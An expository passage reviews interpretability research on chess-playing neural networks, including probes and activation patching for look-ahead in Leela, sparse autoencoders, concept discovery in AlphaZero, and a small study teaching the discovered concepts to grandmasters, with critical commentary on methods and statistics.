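A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the output changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) combined probes with such interventions in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that works much like AlphaZero, with the engine's search switched off. The network is a transformer, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through components called attention heads.

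The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents future moves when it chooses its current move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A network could choose the knight move because similar sacrifices often succeed, or because it represents the rook move that follows.

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the player's next move would land, given the square t where the current move lands:

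Pr(y | t) = softmax((U**h**_y)·(V**h**_t) + c)

Here **h**_y and **h**_t are the activations on a candidate square y and on t, U and V are matrices that the probe learns, and c is a constant. Softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. The probe is bilinear because it multiplies activations from two squares together. It found the right square 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained copy of the network, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

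They then used activation patching, first altering a puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, and recording the activations. Next they ran the original puzzle, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered puzzle. At layer 10, doing this on the landing square of the future move reduced the log-odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle, which excluded the landing square of the current move and the square they had altered, averaged only 0.55.

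The researchers also found an attention head that often carried information from the future move's landing square back to the current move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero had an effect big enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent. These interventions are much stronger evidence of look-ahead than the probe alone, although they don't reveal the full algorithm.

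The result also depends on which puzzles the researchers used. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83 per cent of those, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's move, often because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in puzzles without this feature, so a different selection could have led to a more cautious conclusion.

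The later paper *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles it calls "forgotten" and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead. If so, a network can compute useful information about the future without that information determining its move.

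### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work no longer begins with a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation **x** as a list **h** that is mostly zeros, and then to reconstruct the activation from that list. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), a study of a network trained on the board game Othello, gives the quantity that the autoencoder minimises:

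‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**h**‖₁

The first term measures how far the reconstruction **x̂** is from the original. The second penalises large entries in **h**, much like the sparsity penalty in a probe, so each entry, called a feature, is active on relatively few inputs. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it stands for. They can train the autoencoder without labels, but they can interpret a feature only if they recognise the concept it stands for.

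In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a variation on this technique to study a newer Leela network. They trained sparse models to imitate the main components in every layer, rather than to reconstruct activations. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same kind of situation. Features from one type of sparse model averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

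Because the rules of chess are exact, the researchers could also check their descriptions of some features. A feature they described as detecting enemy knights was active on every enemy knight in their sample and nowhere else. Another seemed to detect squares where the enemy queen threatened checkmate in one. The description was correct for 67 per cent of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 10 per cent of the squares that fitted the description. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to descriptions that are broader than the features, so that several features each detect part of what one description covers.

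These features can help explain a network's mistakes. In one position White had a checkmate in one move, but without search the network gave it a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues suppressed features and measured how the move probabilities changed. They found that the network put too much weight on defence around a pawn on g2. This is a single case, but a student could learn more from it about when to distrust the network than from a list of its recommended moves.

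*Chessformer* (2026) applies a similar method to Maia-3, a chess model from a family designed to predict human moves. The paper links each feature's activity to particular squares, which makes the feature easier to interpret. The researchers annotated the first 20 features from each layer instead of choosing the clearest examples. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this sample gives a fairer impression of how many make sense.

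Researchers can still read too much into these features. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method's known problems include duplicate features and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a game whose hidden rule the researchers already knew, so they could compare the features with the rule and with the agent's strategy. This is a useful check on the method, but it isn't available when researchers are trying to learn something no one knows.

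### Knowledge that is present but has little effect

Maia-2, an earlier model in the Maia family, is a clear example of the difference between what a network represents and what it uses. The user specifies a player's rating, and Maia-2 predicts that player's moves, including the mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicted a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move at higher settings, with the same parameters throughout.

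Probes trained on Maia-2 for 172 concepts, including threats and king safety, had an average accuracy of about 96 per cent. For a typical concept, accuracy barely changed with the player rating given to the network. Maia-2 could therefore represent a threat while predicting a move that ignored it. The stable accuracy is not very surprising by itself, because the network receives the same board at every rating and the board determines all 172 labels.

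The interventions are more informative. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into move predictions. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent on new positions. Because the earlier layers were unchanged, their activations must already have contained most of the information needed to find the best move. In a separate experiment, strengthening relevant features from a sparse autoencoder raised the share to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for random features.

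The retrained layer had learned from many examples of correct answers, so its success does not show how close the original network was to finding them. Jiao and colleagues also caution that the final layer may not be the cause of the weaker play. But their results mean that a network's mistakes are weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Someone hoping to learn from a network may benefit from looking for knowledge that its moves do not reveal.

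### Concepts that no one has labelled

These probes could not have found a concept missing from the researchers' list. A supervised probe needs labels, and to produce them someone has to understand the concept well enough to write a program for it or recognise examples. Supervised probes therefore find only knowledge that people and machines share. Schut and colleagues make the same criticism of studying AlphaZero's games through human concepts, which is one reason they searched for concept vectors without labels.

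McGrath and colleagues' results show how much such a map can leave out. Most of their probe scores stopped rising about halfway through AlphaZero's network. The later layers might mainly select moves, or they might calculate things that none of the tested concepts covered. Sparse autoencoders and other unsupervised methods can find patterns there, but people still have to interpret them, and they may have most to learn from the patterns that are hardest to recognise.

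Known concepts are still useful for describing anything new. Researchers who find an unfamiliar direction in AlphaZero's activations can check how well material, mobility, king safety and other known concepts predict it. If they predict it almost perfectly, the direction is probably a combination of familiar ideas. If not, it could be new knowledge, a familiar idea missing from the list, or noise.

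## Finding concepts that people do not already have

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues ran only one experiment without labels, which used single positions and left out AlphaZero's search. Schut and colleagues used the search as a source of labels. Before AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares the line of play it expects with others that it rates lower. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the preferred line from the others. Most of the directions they found were useless, so they kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

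### Positions where two versions disagree

Schut and colleagues started with positions from AlphaZero's own games. They ran two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, on these positions and kept the ones where the two policy outputs favoured different moves. This mostly removes positions that test only basics, such as a queen being worth more than a rook, because both versions have learned them. The remaining positions are more likely to require ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

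At this step the method already depends on game results, through the Elo gap. That gap is only an average, so in a particular position the weaker version may have found the better move. The two moves may also be equally good, as the Berlin defence and its alternative seem to be, although AlphaZero's choice between them differed sharply from one training run to another.

### Comparing the chosen line with worse ones

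AlphaZero next runs its full search from each position. The researchers record the rollout (a path through the search tree) that it prefers and an inferior one that it visited less often or valued less. They ignore pairs that are too close, since AlphaZero may have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues set the minimum gap at 0.20 in estimated value, 10 per cent in visits, or both. Since the value output runs from −1 to +1, a gap of 0.20 equals a tenth of a point in expected score.

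The network produces an activation for every position in both rollouts. Call these **z**ₜ⁺ for the preferred line and **z**ₜ⁻ for the inferior one, where t counts the moves played so far. The method then looks for a concept vector **v** that solves this problem:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ⁻ for every t up to T

The product **v**·**z** measures how strongly a position expresses the concept, so the concept must be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the alternative at every depth. The preprint uses a depth T of 5 or 10. The L1 norm, ‖**v**‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**, as in a probe's sparsity penalty. Schut and colleagues minimise it because a unit of knowledge should contain nothing irrelevant.

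AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. Here the researchers reverse the inequality. This only changes the sign of **v**, so the optimisation can't distinguish a plan to achieve something from a plan to avoid its opposite, and a person has to decide which description fits.

Many vectors can satisfy a single comparison, so the researchers add inferior lines that branch off from the preferred line later. For example, a line might match AlphaZero's preferred line for two moves and then go wrong, and the vector must score the preferred line higher from that point on too. Because the added lines share their early moves with the preferred line, a vector can less easily succeed by picking up an incidental difference. The researchers hope the added lines also make a vector less likely to mix several concepts.

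The labels in this step come indirectly from game results, not from people. AlphaZero's value output was trained to predict those results, and its values guide the search that determines which line counts as better. The preprint also describes checking the value estimates by self-play, which uses actual results. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects this work to Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods for finding concepts should scale to superhuman systems. The AlphaZero method is unsupervised only in the sense that it needs no human labels. Using it elsewhere would still require a trustworthy way to tell better lines from worse ones.

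### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only three numbers and we compare two lines at two depths. Subtracting the worse line's activation from the better line's gives (1, 0, −1) at the first depth and (0.5, 1, 0) at the second. If we require the better line to score at least 1 higher each time, the vector (v₁, v₂, v₃) has to satisfy

v₁ − v₃ ≥ 1

0.5v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

Many vectors satisfy the inequalities, including (0, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 0), which both have an L1 norm of 2. The smallest solution is (1, 0.5, 0), with a norm of 1.5. Adding half of the first inequality to the second gives v₁ + v₂ − 0.5v₃ ≥ 1.5. The left-hand side cannot exceed the L1 norm, so the norm must be at least 1.5.

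The solution has two non-zero entries, although (2, 0, 0) also works and has only one. The L1 norm is a convenient substitute for sparsity, but minimizing it doesn't always give the sparsest vector.

The published formula omits the required margin of 1. Without it, the vector (0, 0, 0) satisfies every inequality, because 0 ≥ 0, and has the smallest possible norm, so the formula selects it. Schut and colleagues obtained usable vectors, so they must have excluded this solution somehow. Their preprint names a standard solver, cvxpy, but mentions no margin or rescaling that would exclude it.

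Anyone who reimplements the method therefore has to choose a fix, and the choice can matter. The size of the margin does not, because doubling it doubles the vector without changing its direction. But if we kept the printed inequalities and instead required the two differences in score to add up to 1, the smallest vector would be (⅔, 0, 0), which gives the second number no weight.

A real layer also gives the optimisation far more freedom than this example does. Even with several late branches, ten moves produce only a few dozen inequalities, while a vector for layer 19 has 16,384 entries. Some vector will almost always satisfy all the inequalities, even if AlphaZero chose its line at random. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues expect many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position, so most of the selection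 happens in the filters.

### Tests on labelled concepts

Schut and colleagues first tried the optimisation on concepts that people had already labelled. In the simplest version, each position known to contain the concept adds an inequality that **v** must satisfy. They then tested whether the resulting vector also worked on new examples. They concluded that the method finds high-quality vectors and needs relatively little data.

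The preprint adds an amplification test, which strengthens a concept's vector in the network's activations to see how the network's play changes. If the network uses the vector to choose moves, strengthening it should make moves that apply the concept more likely.

These tests show that the optimisation can recover concepts when it has reliable labels from many positions. Discovery is harder because each new vector comes from the lines that branch out of a single position, so an intervention would be especially useful there. Researchers could remove a new vector from the activations and check whether AlphaZero stops finding its usual move in new positions that are supposed to need the concept, but still finds good moves elsewhere.

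### Choosing which layers to search

The researchers also had to decide where in the network to look, so they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build every activation in the set. The activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, for example, because the third is the sum of the other two.

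| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, or about 5 per cent more. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, the difference is about 3.5 per cent. AlphaZero's games span slightly fewer directions at the input, so a greater variety of raw board positions doesn't explain the gap. Schut and colleagues take these differences as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts absent from human games, and they searched layers 19 and 23 for them.

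The evidence is thin. The paper describes the rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. The rank gives a direction that barely appears in one strange position as much weight as one that shapes every game. The researchers chose 17,184 positions so that the sample would be larger than every layer and would not cap the rank, but human games outside the sample could still add new directions. It would help to know how much the rank varies between samples of grandmaster games. If it varied by several hundred, a gap of 412 would mean little.

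### Testing whether another network can learn the concept

Schut and colleagues measure each concept's teachability, or how well another agent can learn it, by using its vector to build a small course for a weaker version of AlphaZero.

The course consists of prototypes, positions that show the concept strongly. To find them, the researchers run AlphaZero's search on other positions and keep those where **v** scores the preferred line at least as high as an inferior one at every depth. A vector that fits only the position it came from will have no prototypes. The researchers then randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

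Next they choose a student from the copies of AlphaZero saved during training. It should understand chess but not the concept, so they measure how often it shares the teacher's first choice:

agreement = (test positions where student and teacher rank the same move first) / (all test positions)

The student is the latest saved copy with an agreement below 0.2. During the course, the researchers adjust its parameters to reduce

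Σ KL(**π**_teacher(x), **π**_student(x)), where KL(**p**, **q**) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum runs over the training prototypes x and the second over the possible moves a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when student and teacher give every move the same probability. Suppose the teacher gives a queen move 0.8 and a rook capture 0.2, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss for that position is about 0.83. If training moves the student to 0.6 for the queen move and 0.4 for the rook capture, the loss falls to about 0.09. The student now ranks the queen move first, as the teacher does, so the agreement measure counts the position as a match.

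A weak student might improve after studying any position with a strong teacher. The researchers therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games and tested all the students on both new prototypes and new random positions. In the results they show, the student was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 iterations into its training. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level on the concept that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

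This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, under which a concept could drop out because even early versions of AlphaZero already found most of the moves. We therefore can't tell how many of the removed concepts were too easy and how many the student failed to learn.

The comparison with random positions has a weakness too. Students that studied the prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes seem to be better training material in general. Perhaps they are unusually instructive, or contain clearer mistakes for a weak player to correct. A stricter comparison would train other students on the prototypes of a different concept. If students trained on concept A improved on concept A much more than students trained on concept B did, general improvement could not explain the difference.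 Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would produce no improvement, which would be evidence against any selection of positions working.

The student never trained on the test positions, so, as they also point out, it can't have memorised them. But two positions from the same game or opening can be almost identical, and a random split may put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping all positions from a game in the same set would remove this worry.

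An earlier copy of AlphaZero also has advantages as a student that a person lacks. It has the same architecture as its teacher and already shares many of its features. For each prototype, it receives the teacher's probability for every move, and it can go through the whole set 50 times. A grandmaster sees a handful of positions with some suggested continuations. There may well be concepts that the network can learn but a person can't, or the reverse. Schut and colleagues use this stage to narrow down the concepts and leave the final test to human experts, since it is hard to know beforehand which ones people can learn.

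Game results matter here because the procedure treats the teacher's first choice as the correct answer. If the teacher were wrong about a position, a student that learned the mistake would be scored as having improved. A more direct test would have the trained student play its untrained copy from new prototype positions and count the wins. This would still take little compute, and it would measure playing strength rather than agreement with the teacher.

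### Testing whether the concept is new to people

Human games enter the method again in the novelty filter. Schut and colleagues apply a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to the activations from AlphaZero's games. It produces a list of directions, starting with those that account for most of the activations. They do the same for the human games, then try to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions on each list:

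novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

The error is the squared distance between the vector and its best reconstruction. For example, take the concept vector (3, 4) and one direction from each list. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (3, 0), with an error of 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 4), with an error of 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7, so the direction from AlphaZero's games reconstructs this vector better.

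AlphaZero's games span more directions, so using every direction would give its list an advantage. The researchers therefore use the same number of directions, k, for both lists and repeat the calculation for several values of k. They keep a concept only if its score is positive every time. The printed formula mistakenly takes its directions from a matrix whose columns have one entry per position, which is the wrong length to rebuild a concept vector. The correct directions are in the decomposition's other matrix, usually written V.

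The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. Together, the two stages left about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

This filter tests what appears in games, which is an imperfect guide to what experts know. Grandmasters may understand an idea well but seldom use it, because their opponents also understand it and avoid the positions where it works. Ideas that are common in puzzles or endgame books may be rare in tournaments. Players can also reach a pattern by chance without anyone recognising its value, and the filter would then classify it as human knowledge. Both lists also come from AlphaZero's network, so they describe how AlphaZero represents human games, which may differ greatly from how the players thought about them.

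The test probably favours AlphaZero as well. Every candidate vector comes from lines that AlphaZero preferred in positions from its own games, so we would expect it to resemble other activations from those games even if the idea behind it were old. One could check this simply by running familiar concepts, such as forks and king safety, through the same filter. If most of them passed, a positive score would be weak evidence of novelty.

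Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective. They argue that people can describe almost any new chess idea with old words such as "sacrifice" or "long-term weakness", yet the idea may be new in the positions where AlphaZero applies it. A truly new concept might need a new word. They chose a numerical measure to avoid arguing over descriptions, which is reasonable, but the measure doesn't establish what experts know. Researchers could get closer to that by asking several grandmasters whether they recognised the idea behind a set of prototypes, with some sets built from known concepts for comparison.

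The novelty filter is the only stage that does not use game results. It would accept a new kind of blunder as readily as a new insight, so the earlier stages have to remove the blunders.

### What a surviving concept looks like

Schut and colleagues give an example in which White appears to have a strong attack, with its queen and rooks near Black's exposed king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan eases the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise, but according to the paper it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

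The researchers describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it. Switching the attack from one wing to the other is an old idea in chess, so any new knowledge here would be about when to do it. A set of prototypes might teach that better than a description, but different readers could see different patterns in the same positions.

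To help interpret the vectors they discovered, the researchers built a graph linking them to labelled concepts. One discovered concept had positive links to and from recapturing material. It also had a positive link to White's "space", the area of the board that White controls, and a negative link from it. The researchers suggest that the plan aims to gain space and so appears more often when White has little of it. This is plausible, but someone who expected a link with space could probably have explained the opposite signs too.

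The method also misses concepts, because it finds only those that correspond to a single direction and looks for one concept per plan, although a plan may combine several. Schut and colleagues reply that researchers have used linear methods to extract complex concepts from many kinds of network, and that they needed to find only some useful concepts. This reply is enough for their own aim, but not for Filan's goal of knowing everything that a program has learned, because the number of concepts that survive does not show how many the method missed.

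### Later work on the same problem

Researchers outside Google DeepMind can't repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues published the prototypes they used with human participants. For work on the activations, the open-source Leela Chess Zero is the natural substitute.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied the idea of contrasting lines to Leela and released the code. He paired the activation at the starting position with one from later in a good line, then did the same with an inferior line. He trained a sparse autoencoder with two groups of features, one meant to capture what the good and inferior lines shared and the other what distinguished them.

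The separation was only partly successful. A linear classifier that used the distinguishing features to tell good lines from bad ones reached an F1 score of 0.566. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and guessing would score about 0.5 if good and bad lines were equally common. The shared features scored 0.537, although they should have been useless for this task, and all the features together scored 0.578. Poupart could interpret some features, including one that seemed to concern the safety of pieces and another that responded to threats by rooks, but he chose these examples by hand.

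These weak scores are compatible with the AlphaZero results, because Poupart's classifier had to separate good lines from bad ones across many positions, while each of Schut and colleagues' vectors needs to work only where its concept applies. But the scores suggest that no simple signal in Leela's activations marks a good plan in general. They also illustrate how much easier it is to fit a vector to one position than to find one that works across many.

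In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be decoded with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from the deeper ones. This fits Schut and colleagues' decision to look for new concepts late in the network, but it doesn't show that the deeper layers contain new knowledge, since probe scores can fall for other reasons, as with "imbalance" in AlphaZero.

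*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* puts the same network's rating at 2750 in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. Much of what looks alien in such a network could be memory of standard positions, which would be of little use to a learner. Schut and colleagues examined only standard positions. Testing whether AlphaZero's concepts still help from shuffled starting positions would be a good way to see how general they are.

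### Writing candidate concepts as programs

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, kept the comparison between good and bad lines but did not look inside a network. In their method, called BinProp, a language model proposes a concept, or motif, as a short program that returns true or false for any position. They test each motif on 100,000 positions that the engine Stockfish rates as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 it rates as clearly worse. "Ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between these two percentages is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate one it already has. Each language model gets 100 attempts.

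BinProp explains a move by looking for motifs that tend to be true after that move and false after a weaker alternative. The researchers tested this on 100 positions from master games. They showed the language model four positions from good continuations and four from bad ones, then graded its motifs on 24 new positions. Eight of these came from lines that start with the best move but later lose the advantage through a mistake. In one case, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original good and bad positions, but it was also true after one of these mistakes, so it could not explain the advantage.

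A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups of eight. When the researchers simply asked language models for motifs, the best model averaged 17.3 per cent. With BinProp, all eight models scored higher than that, and the best reached 29.6 per cent.

This is still low. A program that answered true or false at random would average about 35 per cent, by a simple binomial calculation. The comparison is a little unfair to the motifs, because positions from the same game resemble one another, so a real motif will often be true in all three groups and score zero. Random answers rarely score zero. Even so, most of these motifs are far from a reliable explanation of why one move is better.

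BinProp's results are much easier to inspect than a list of 16,384 numbers, since anyone who can read the program knows exactly when a motif applies. Many of the motifs are familiar, such as having more material or two bishops against one. Others are less familiar, such as one that checks whether the opponent has a much larger share of legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves. But language models learn about chess largely from human writing, so we expect them to recombine human ideas more often than find new ones. Press and Golubev also say that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reflects the engine's own reasoning.

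BinProp uses Stockfish's evaluations at every stage to determine which positions are good, so it depends on a reliable evaluator at least as heavily as the AlphaZero method does. Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices (95 per cent confidence interval 48.5 to 70.9), so the overall preference could be due to chance. They were judging explanations of positions in front of them, so we can't tell from their choices whether they would have found better moves in new positions.

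## Teaching extracted concepts to experts and measuring the result

Schut and colleagues gave the concepts that passed their filters to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players, so an idea new to them is probably new to almost everyone. Each did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions. But the study was small and had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning the concepts.

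### How the grandmasters studied

In the first phase, each grandmaster received 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts, and wrote down a move and the thinking behind it. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero calculated. The third phase tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report in their preprint that the players worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A player with 12 puzzles therefore had about five minutes to study each solution.

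The researchers never named or described a concept, so the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the puzzles had in common. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on one theme, but they usually tell the student what the theme is.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
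| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

The counts come from the journal version, which does not identify the players. Its last row is slightly inconsistent, because it lists a final score of 7 out of 15 but a gain of 6 percentage points, when that score would be a gain of 9. Both the 6-point gain and the preprint's 44 per cent match a score of 7 out of 16. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. In total, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent).

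### What so few puzzles can show

The journal version adds that the researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so we can calculate how often luck alone would produce such results. Suppose the teaching had no effect and each grandmaster could solve the same puzzles whichever phase they appeared in. The random split would then put all five of the first player's solvable puzzles in the third phase about 2 per cent of the time. For the other three players, a split at least as favourable as the actual one would happen 21, 33 and 44 per cent of the time.

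Luck would produce a total gain as large as the four grandmasters' about 2 per cent of the time, so an easier final test probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But much of the evidence comes from the first grandmaster. For the other three together, the figure is about 11 per cent.

Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. If the breakdown is right, that standard error is too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error would be about 0.32 even if the changes were as uniform as possible. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which still passes the usual test for statistical significance,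 but by a much smaller margin.

The journal version calls the study a proof of concept and says that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions, which seems fair.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One of the first-phase puzzles shows what the players were trying to learn. The grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to move, except that the black pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

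That pawn matters because Black's king soon moves behind it. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, a black knight moves and uncovers an attack on White's queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight. Black takes the queen with a bishop, and White captures that bishop. On the scale beginners learn, White has exchanged a queen worth 9 points for two pieces worth 6 in total. But White has the better position, because the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

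The grandmaster missed the bishop move and also failed another puzzle for the same concept, in which AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of White's own king several moves later. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn sacrifice "not natural". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, but solved two of the four new ones after studying the solutions.

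It is not obvious what the player learned. Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two puzzles may not be clear. They describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term goals, often to improve piece placement, but many good chess moves would fit that description.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, gives a simpler explanation of why grandmasters missed such moves. It argues that strong players often know the idea and see that it might apply, but reject the move because they overlook something in the variations. In the bishop puzzle, a player could understand the point of provoking the pawn and still not see that the queen sacrifice works. Such a player would lack calculating ability, which AlphaZero has in abundance and a few examples can't teach.

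### Moves that players considered and rejected

The preprint contains some support for this account. Grandmasters sometimes named AlphaZero's move in their written comments, then talked themselves out of it and chose another, which the researchers call overthinking. A player who does this has found the idea but misjudged it, so the score understates what the player can see. A higher score after the lessons could also exaggerate what they taught, because seeing AlphaZero's solutions might have given players the confidence to play the kind of move they had already considered in the first phase, without teaching them a new idea.

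The preprint also describes a less successful case, in which AlphaZero valued space above material, the total worth of a side's pieces and pawns. It advanced a pawn to g4 in one position and to a4 in another. Advancing a pawn can take squares away from the opponent's pieces, but pawns never move backwards, so any weakness the advance leaves behind is permanent. When a player gives up material for space, the loss is easy to count, but the benefit may take many moves to appear.

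Human players have good reason to be cautious here, because controlling more space helps only if the player keeps finding moves that exploit it, and AlphaZero is much better at that than any person. A grandmaster who declines the trade fails the puzzle, whether they didn't grasp the concept or understood it and doubted they could make it work.

### What else could explain the gain

The researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. According to the preprint, they did not remove puzzles in which another move was equally good, so a grandmaster could lose the point for choosing that move. They also marked a correct move wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. That rule guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the score depend on the marker's judgement, and a marker who knows which answers came after the lessons may mark those answers more generously.

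Because AlphaZero's moves are the answer key, players can also improve by learning what kind of answer the test counts as correct. The first grandmaster got all 12 puzzles wrong and then saw 12 solutions, which would give anyone good reason to distrust the natural move next time. The journal version calls this possibility priming and replies that elite players already look for non-obvious ideas. They do, but before the second phase they could not have known how often such ideas would be counted as correct on this test.

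A control group would help show whether the concepts caused the improvement. Its players could study AlphaZero positions unrelated to the tested concepts, then take the same final test. If they improved just as much, the gain would come from priming or general practice. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison for networks by training them on random positions, but neither version of the paper includes one for people. Nobody measured whether the grandmasters used the concepts in later games.

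### Trying moves against the engine

Players can't learn what is wrong with their own move from a list of AlphaZero's preferred moves. Schut and colleagues suggest an interactive version in which players could make a move and see AlphaZero's reply. In the bishop puzzle, a grandmaster who preferred e3 could play it and see how Black equalises, or try the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7 and see it fail. Go professionals improved after Leela Zero's release, which is consistent with the idea that this kind of access helps, but nobody has tested it with extracted concepts.

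An engine can also choose moves that its partner can follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built such engines using two forms of team chess. In one, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess.

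The best engine in the coin-toss game looked two moves ahead (one by each side), considered which partner might play each of them and chose the move with the best average prospects. Teams with this engine scored 66 per cent against teams with Leela as the strong partner. In ordinary chess, the same engine scored 14 per cent against Leela. In hand and brain, the best engine was Maia with a search added. It scored 60 per cent as a partner and less than 1 per cent alone.

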